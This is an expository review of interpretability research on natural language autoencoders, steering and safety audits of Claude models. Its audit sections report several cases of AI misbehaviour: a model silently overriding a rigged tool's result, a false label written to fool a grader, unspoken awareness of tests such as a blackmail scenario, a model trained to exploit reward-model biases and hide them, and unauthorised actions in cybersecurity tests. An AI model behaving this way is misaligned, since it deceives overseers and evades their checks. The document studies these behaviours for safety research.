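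This can lead to a code, like that of the imagined verbalizer that writes "king" whenever a text is a dry chronicle. Something similar happened in Dingeto's experiments on artificial stories, where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims kept their influence. The false wording therefore worked mainly as a code between the two models that had trained together.

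### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the reward, which can give nothing for information that is true but incomplete. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point in one of four directions: east (1, 0), west (−1, 0), north (0, 1) or south (0, −1). It actually points east, and the description narrows it down to "east or west". That rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to return a single direction. If it guesses east, the squared error is 0 when the answer is east and 4 when it is west, or 2 on average. Without the description, the best average error is also 2. In general, when the activation *h* and the reconstruction both have length 1, the lowest average error is

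2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. East and west cancel out, so *μ* is zero with or without the hint, and the verbalizer earns nothing for giving it.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstructor's task. It now receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise:

noisy copy = *a* · *h* + *b* · noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

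Suppose the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy, after dividing by *a*, is (0.55, 0.5), which lies between east and north. Without a description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "east or west" rules out north, so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. The partial hint now earns a large reward. The full method adds up the errors over many noise levels, because the reconstructor doesn't need the description when there is almost no noise, and again has little else to use when there is almost nothing but noise.

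The next table compares the released NLAs, NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with the standard method, and Flow-NLA. Anthropic has not released an NLA for Apertus, an open Swiss model.

| Target model | Training | Properties of the source identified | Assertions without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
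| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as the standard ones and contained fewer unsupported assertions and writing defects. Its main effect was to prevent most of the deterioration during training. Most assertions still lacked support, so the descriptions remained unreliable. The argument about directions explains why the new reward credits more kinds of true information, but not why false statements become rarer. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward could still favour unsupported wording, and that it may not account for the whole improvement because they ran the models in different ways.

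A more direct remedy is to penalise false statements. For the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward, based on a language model's comparison of each description with the text and several possible continuations. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the verbalizer lost some ability to name concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they had penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer had learned to avoid the penalty by being vague, with phrases such as "academic event or presentation announcement", much like the oracle answers that Jakkli and colleagues complained about.

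Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. The method, RECAP, adds small predictors during the target's training so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In a small pretrained language model, the verbalizer stated them correctly only 44–46% of the time, but an independent probe could separate its true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and only if the developer is willing to train the target differently.

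### True of the text and true of the network

All these rates of false statements come from comparing a description with the source text. They don't measure whether the description is true of the network's internal state, because a statement can be wrong about the text and still be right about that state.

Suppose a text about a Korean dynasty names no king, but a description of the target's activations states that the text mentions King Jungjong. The statement is false, but if the target represents Jungjong as a likely next topic, the description has reported something real in the activations and wrongly attributed it to the text.

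Lek and colleagues' judge leaves out statements about hidden computation and predictions of what comes next, because the source can't confirm them. Bazzani and Mossing's extra reward also ignores statements about the model's inner state, so it doesn't directly train the verbalizer to make them more accurate. Yet these are often the statements an investigator most wants to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the evidence for their signs of a reliable claim covers only claims about the input. If "Korean history" appears in the descriptions of ten neighbouring tokens, the text is probably about Korean history. An investigator who finds "the model suspects a test" in all ten has to assume that repetition is as good a sign for claims about the model as for claims about the text.

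## Whether a report explains a decision

A report can accurately describe the medical model's activations without explaining to the patient why the model answered "reflux". To explain that decision, a report has to identify something that would have changed the answer if it had been different. It should also help a reader predict how the model will respond to different inputs.

### What an explanation has to deliver

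Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a coding mistake that shows why both requirements matter. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function with two parameters, max and min. The function computes

floor(*r* × max) + min,

where *r* is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. After a change that only renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30:

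effect of the names = 26/30 − 1/30 ≈ 0.83

The names therefore caused the mistakes. One explanation is that names suggesting a lower and an upper limit lead Gemma to misjudge the range. This is a better explanation than "renaming them a and b fixes it" because a reader can apply it to other cases. It implies that other names of that kind should cause mistakes too, and they did. The error rate was 57% with "upper" and "lower", and 20% with "range" and "offset". Showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script left the error rate at 93%, which rules out the surrounding code as the cause. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by how well they support predictions like these, a standard called *counterfactual simulatability*.

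A model's own stated reason can fail this test. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always picked it, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the show was moved to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's position had mattered most, as position had in Nisbett and Wilson's study of people choosing stockings.

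One objection is that a cause can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose the patient's guess and a note from a family doctor both point to reflux, and either is enough to produce that answer. Deleting just one of them leaves the answer unchanged. The remedy is to also test deleting both, but each additional possible cause doubles the number of versions of the input. Ten possible causes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, so an investigator has to choose which to try.

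Another objection, from *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), is that a model could pass every behavioural test of its explanation without drawing on the cause of its answer when it wrote the explanation. A patient who only wants to know whether the guess mattered can accept this, but someone who claims that a particular internal state produced the answer also needs evidence from changing that state.

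Predicting an answer is also easier than explaining it. The judge used by Lek and colleagues, given only the released NLAs' descriptions, predicted whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with scores of 65 to 84 out of 100. If a description mentions a request for weapons instructions, a reader can easily predict a refusal but still doesn't know which part of the request caused it.

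### Why a true report may not explain the answer

A network can represent a fact without using it for the decision in question, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the fact the probe detects. This is also why Claude could name French as the language while it continued to write Spanish. Training is arguably unlikely to produce representations that never help, so a represented fact probably affects some output, but it may be a different one. For example, the medical model might represent heart disease because it will soon have to advise the patient when to seek help, and still choose its diagnosis without using that representation.

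An NLA's training does little to separate these cases, since a description can be rewarded just for identifying the activation. In Šekrst and Geld's example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how Texas helps answer a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

A report also usually covers very little of the computation. A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 activations for a case description of 500 tokens, and an ordinary NLA description covers one of them. The important activations may be in unexpected places. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two models to judge real-life conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the person describing the conflict was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to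 62.5%, but they found an explicit mention of it in only 113 of its 500 responses. For the other model, a version of Gemma, they found an explicit mention in 4 of 500 responses.

To locate the influence, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model would behave as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They measured which edits mattered and found that many were at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Copying the model's own activations at these positions from one run to the other confirmed that the positions carried a substantial part of the influence. An investigator who read descriptions only at meaningful words in the model's reasoning could easily have missed it.

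Everything that affects the next token must eventually reach the residual stream at the last position, so a reporter that reads the final layer there has access to the whole result. That result may be little more than a strong preference for "reflux", with no record of how it arose. Reading earlier layers and more positions gives a better chance of finding how the network reached it, but produces many more descriptions to interpret.

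A broad summary can also omit a small factor that decided the answer. Suppose the medical model scores reflux at 5.1 and angina at 5.0, and without the patient's guess it would have scored reflux at 4.9. The guess added only 0.2, but it changed the answer from angina to reflux. A summary could cover the symptoms, the topic and the tone, which account for nearly all of both scores, and leave out the guess.

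Im and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen in practice. They trained their editing network in two ways, rewarding it either for reproducing the activations from the other version of the prompt or for reproducing the model's next-token probabilities. The network trained on activations reproduced them better but recovered less of the change in behaviour, 20.4% against 47.8% for one model. For Gemma, its edits left the probabilities further from their target than making no edit. These networks weren't NLAs, but an NLA's reward also measures distance between activations and gives no extra weight to differences that affect the output.

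Omission isn't inevitable, since Lek and colleagues found that NLA training made descriptions better at distinguishing closely related texts. Researchers can also run the medical model with and without the guess, subtract one activation from the other and describe what remains. The subtraction largely removes the shared symptoms and tone. But researchers can already tell whether the guess changed the answer by comparing the two runs, so the description can only help explain how.

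### Editing a report and steering with the difference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA's reconstructor to test whether its descriptions are connected to what the model does. They edit a description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the target's own activation. With *R* for the reconstructor,

Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

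α sets the strength of the change. Suppose the target's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. The reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the original text and (0.8, 0) for the edited one. Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, −0.6), which has direction (0, −1). With α = 0.5, the new activation is (3, 4) + 0.5 × 5 × (0, −1) = (3, 1.5).

A simpler method is to replace the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, scaled to the original length. In the example, that gives (5, 0). Scaling raises the first number from 3 to 5, although the edit had nothing to do with it, because it is the only nonzero number left and the length must stay 5. Direct replacement also carries any reconstruction errors into the target, whereas subtraction cancels errors that the two rebuilt activations share.

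#### From rabbit to mouse

For the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They added the resulting vector to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. Steering succeeded about half the time. At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with roughly equal counts. Some of the other completions were garbled, and one ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

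Direct replacement didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. This suggests the choice of layer matters, though the two experiments also used different models. Steering on Opus only partly worked, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this may be because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is reconstructed imperfectly.

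The edited text contains "mouse" and "house", so the vector might simply make these words more likely, whatever the model had planned. The researchers' next experiment avoids this problem.

#### From reward to penalty

In this experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd number without the formula.

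The NLA's descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers, especially at the bracket that closes the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that token, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token only. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did with a random vector. All its answers were still numbers. The edit added neither an odd number nor an instruction to give one, so the change is hard to explain as the vector merely making the words in the edited text more likely.

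Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle. Small changes to the wording, and even numerical details of how the computer runs the model, can affect whether it answers with even or odd numbers. The experiment also appears impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

They interpret the result as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. On that reading, the experiment would show that something at that token affects the choice, but not whether that something is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

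#### What an edit can confirm

A successful edit doesn't prove that the original description was true. Even if an NLA's description of a plan to write "rabbit" was false, its reconstructor might still turn the edited text into a vector that makes the model write "mouse".

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested edits with more controls. Qwen3-1.7B often stops during a mathematics problem to check its work, beginning a new paragraph with a word such as "Wait". Vitenko edited NLA descriptions from the ends of paragraphs, replacing the last part, which predicts what comes next, with a prediction of either doubt or a continued solution. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after a single weak intervention.

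| Vector added | Where the model had continued normally | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the "doubt" edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the "continue" edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its text described, and the random vector had little effect. But the "doubt" text contained the word "Wait", so the problem with "mouse" applies here too. Vitenko also averaged the "continue" vectors from 35 places in one solution and added the average at paragraph breaks in new problems. This shortened answers to a standard set of school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

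One description from that solution quoted a sentence that wasn't in it, so an NLA's text can be partly false and still yield a useful vector. Vitenko did not test whether the same edits would work on hand-written text that didn't come from an activation. If they did, the steering would be evidence about the reconstructor, but only weak evidence about whether the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

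Interventions can also mislead because changing one part of an activation can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway, as work cited in *What Would Falsify It?* shows. Suppose the medical model's activation has two numbers. The first is 2 when the patient offers a guess and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although the diagnosis would change if it weren't. A researcher who wrongly believes that the diagonal direction (1, 1) encodes the guess removes that direction from (2, 0) and gets (1, −1). The diagnosis changes because the second number is no longer 0, and the researcher concludes that the model had been using the guess.

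Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely checking descriptions by editing them. An investigator would change the part about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the NLA's score provides no support for that part. If it does, the investigator can steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with the claim. Adding Vitenko's missing control, a text unrelated to the activation, would make the check much stronger.

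### A calculator that gave the wrong answer

During an audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model to compute a simple sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the system prompt, the user couldn't see tool outputs, but the model had to report results accurately, so the omission could have been deliberate deception.

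The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

#### How an attribution graph works

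To check this account, they used an *attribution graph*, a diagram of estimated influences between features inside a model. Each node is an active feature at some position, and each link shows how much one node contributes to another or to the output. A common way to estimate a contribution is to multiply a feature's activity, *f*, by the rate at which a small change in it would change the score of interest, *s*:

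contribution ≈ *f* × ∂*s*/∂*f*

Let *s* be the score for "491" minus the score for "492". Suppose a feature for "ends in 91" has an activity of 3.0, and each extra unit raises *s* by 0.8, so it contributes 2.4. A feature for "ends in 92" has an activity of 2.5, and each unit lowers *s* by 0.6, so it contributes −1.5. The total is 0.9, which makes "491" about e⁰·⁹, or 2.5, times as probable as "492". The calculation is based on a small change in each feature's activity, so it can wrongly estimate the effect of switching a feature off completely if the score doesn't change in proportion to the activity.

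Šekrst and Geld describe a further source of error, which arises when researchers build the graph from a replacement model. Researchers train this model to imitate the original with readable features, but the graph's links may not match the original's computation. An intervention on the original model can test this. When researchers prompted Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin". They then suppressed that feature in the original model and added one for California, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

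#### What each method added

In the calculator case, the graph showed "ends in 91" features active across the original sum, before the tool had returned anything. Opus's answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The NLA had provided readable descriptions without anyone having to choose features in advance, and a clue about when deception appeared. The graph added an estimate of how much each number influenced the answer, which the descriptions lacked, and corrected the simpler account that Opus had ignored the tool.

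Both methods use data from the same run, so changing that run would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could suppress the "ends in 91" features and check whether Opus then reports 492. If the explanation is right, Opus should also be more likely to accept the tool's wrong answer when the sum is too hard for it to work out alone.

The NLA may not have been necessary for finding the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for the five most likely explanations. Each model put the right one first in all ten attempts. The researchers already knew the cause, which may have influenced how they worded the description. Even so, the result suggests that the NLA's contribution in this case was to provide evidence for a fairly obvious hypothesis.

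### Testing reports on ordinary behaviour

Case studies show what a tool can do when it works. To find out how often reports help explain ordinary behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and investigates it with edited prompts. CHIVE, which found the max and min mistake, works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times.
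2. An investigating model reads the answers and picks out surprising behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs each time.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

A full investigation costs about one to two dollars. The proposed explanations may still be partly wrong, so the researchers score tools only on the measured results. Each test item is a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. The answer is "yes" if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed by at most 15. The researchers left out edits with effects between those thresholds.

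A predictor model reads the conversation and gives the probability of "yes". In some versions, it can also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) up to five times. It can read the target's activations but can't change them or the prompt, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 items about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
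|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and after an AI agent had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. For conversations under 800 tokens, they supplied NLA descriptions of every token. These didn't help either, so a poor choice of token positions can't fully explain the result.

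#### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 items where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions that the predictor requested stated the causal link in only 3. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of these items, but also in 30% of items where the edit made no difference. These clues added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

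The NLA also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect. A description's failure to mention a cause is weak evidence that the cause is absent, and the predictor apparently relied on it too heavily.

Some individual reports did help. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of computer-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA described this idea at every token of the explanation, without referring to the surrounding code. From this, the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would repeat the mistake if it saw the piece by itself.

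Another misleading report fits the distinction between representing a fact and using it. Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which was both a famous streamer's name and the default value for a different tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't affect Gemma's choice. But changing it stopped Gemma from using the name, so Gemma had copied the default.

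#### How far the negative result reaches

The test covers causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, and many of the behaviours are simple mistakes. In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The best possible score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The link between cause and behaviour might be present in the activations but undetectable with current tools, or it might be visible only in the weights.

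The result is also consistent with the tools' success at finding planted secrets. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. An ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the conversation, so the difficulty is working out which of many visible details mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that claims about what a model believed usually suggest that the belief caused its action. They say this in reply to a possible defence of the tools, that investigators often want to know only what the model believed. For example, learning that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only because it suggests the model wouldn't have bypassed the check otherwise. They still think the tools can provide evidence about internal states that no other method can, but they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as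 merely suggestive.

#### Training models on the experiments

Training on CHIVE's results can also teach a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change what they had just done. They then tested the models on a task outside the training data. A user described a moral conflict and added an opinion about who was at fault, and the model agreed. The model then had to say whether it would have given the same answer without the opinion. This closely resembles the patient's question about the guess.

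In separate training runs, the researchers taught the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, and asked them why they had given their answers. In the table, "mattered" means the opinion made the model's answer much more likely, and "didn't matter" means it made little difference.

| Model | Answers that removing the opinion would change its answer: mattered / didn't matter | Gives the opinion as a reason: mattered / didn't matter |
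|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% / 100% | 1% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% / 9% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% / 0% | 61% / 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B's conversation | 67% / 12% | 100% / 100% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no answers distinguished well between cases where the user's opinion had mattered and cases where it had not. However, its explanations cited the opinion as a cause about equally often in both. Opus, as an outside observer, cited it every time. Such explanations sound perceptive but don't help the user determine whether the opinion mattered in a particular case. The larger Qwen model's explanations were more informative, although its yes-or-no answers remained too cautious.

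The improvement doesn't seem to come from privileged access. On a wider range of CHIVE's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the same was true in reverse. Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but on the narrower task of removing hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on a broader task.

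The researchers also gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the results of further experiments. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than when they read only the conversation, because the explanations' confident claims about the effects of specific edits were often wrong.

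## What reports have found in safety audits

A report can help an investigator decide where to look even if it doesn't identify the cause of a behaviour, and safety auditors mostly use verbal reports this way. Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, and the descriptions pointed to things that did not appear in either model's output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give little weight to any single sentence in a description. They read descriptions from many tokens, look for recurring themes, and check factual claims against the transcript. They treat a recurring theme as a hypothesis and test it with another method, such as editing the prompt or searching the training data. For the rigged calculator, they used an attribution graph.

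### Replies in the wrong language

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. One such prompt mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", which suggests that the word was not the cause. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

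They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so confabulation is an unlikely explanation, because a verbalizer that invented foreign languages at random would have named the wrong ones too.

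The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated Russian prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in Russian. Training on these examples would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from very slight cues. They later found such examples in the data.

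Finding the faulty examples is the clearest success for NLAs in either audit, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. It doesn't quite prove that those examples caused the switching. Retraining the model without them would test this directly.

In another case, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a problem even though its working repeatedly led to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems paired with wrong answers, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

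### A false label for a grader

In a training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer instructions. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output didn't explain why. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader that would score the work and presented the line as a trick to mislead the grader. The system card, the safety document Anthropic published for the model, has a separate section on unspoken awareness of graders.

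Anyone who reads the script can see that the label is false. The NLA's output also includes a claim about the label's purpose, which is harder to check. The model might have written the label to describe what it meant to do, then failed to do it. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could have guessed the purpose of a false label just as a human reader would. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of methods from the system card, explains that the auditors treated a concept as well supported when it appeared consistently at many positions. But researchers have tested this criterion only on claims about the input text, not on claims about intentions.

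Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got their causal evidence about graders from an experiment on Opus 4.6 with the formula that rewarded even numbers. That experiment makes it more plausible that Claude models respond to a grader without mentioning it, but it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in this transcript. A closer test would be to tell Mythos Preview that a person will read every line of the script, and check whether the false label disappears.

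### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. An NLA description from the same transcript included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

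To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an NLA description for each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. It was hard to separate references to a test of an AI from descriptions of the task's format. For example, a description that mentioned the "swebench task format" counted, but one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

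The next table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's announcement. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems used to compare models.

| Transcripts from Opus 4.6 | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Real Claude.ai conversations | under 1% |
| Anthropic's own sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% |

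The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations (seven alignment and nine capability). On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. A separate judge looked for suspicion in the model's own words and found it in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

The researchers used the 4% of ordinary coding sessions that were flagged as a rough noise level. That figure comes from 2 of 50 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and a 6% rate in an evaluation isn't clearly different from ordinary use. However, both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the judge had some reason to flag them.

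#### Checking the measure without knowing the truth

Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They compared evaluations with real use, made evaluations more realistic, and steered the model.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

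Rewriting a prompt changes its text and may also change whether the target model registers it as a test. Evaluations and real conversations can differ in both ways too. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target and can recognise the same benchmarks. If it recovered enough of the text from an activation, it could identify a benchmark that the target hadn't registered as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely with an NLA than with a method that reads the whole transcript, because a single activation gives the verbalizer little to infer from.

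Steering changes a model's activations without changing its prompt. The researchers recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then subtracted activations recorded on a similar prompt without that statement. They added the resulting vector, which was about a tenth as long as a typical activation, at every layer. Measured awareness of being tested rose on all six evaluations, and it fell on all six when they subtracted the vector. The six included two knowledge tests on which the model's outputs never expressed suspicion.

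The increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the NLA reads from a layer to which the researchers have just added the vector and may only be describing that vector. The decreases are better evidence, since they suggest that the unaltered activations already contained some of the same representation. Text recovery could explain the results from changed prompts, and detection of the vector could explain the increases from steering, but neither easily explains all the results.

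#### What the percentages mean

A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 26% chance that it is being tested. It depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has a probability *q* of being flagged, independently of the others, then

P(transcript counts as aware) = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

With *q* = 0.6%, this gives 26%. Sampling 100 tokens from the same transcripts would give 45%. Descriptions from one transcript aren't independent, so the true increase would be smaller, but the choice of 50 tokens is still arbitrary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

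On the blackmail test, the measure came out lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Sampling explains part of this. If a response has 3,000 tokens and mentions the test in a 40-token passage, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage about half the time. But the researchers also read descriptions at tokens right next to such passages, and those descriptions didn't mention a test either. So a low score can't establish that a model was unaware of being tested.

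A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because a model rereading the whole transcript may combine clues that it hadn't combined at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They concede that linear probes could also avoid both problems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Even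 a perfect measure of that awareness wouldn't settle the dispute, because it wouldn't show that awareness changed what the model did. Researchers would have to suppress the awareness and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, someone gives a model a hidden objective and auditors try to find it, so the right answer is known. When Anthropic first played the game, one team of people trained the model and four other teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent.

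The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Part of its training text described an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

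An auditor could easily notice the chocolate, but to win, it had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the earlier game. It could always talk to the target, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the target's training data. The NLA and the SAE were trained only on generic text.

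| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins 12–15% of the time, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | Wins more often | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, including the invented study | No gain | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the auditor got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the NLA on the response. Some of the resulting descriptions included the phrase "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA helped auditors make this connection, but those that had it didn't find significantly more habits.

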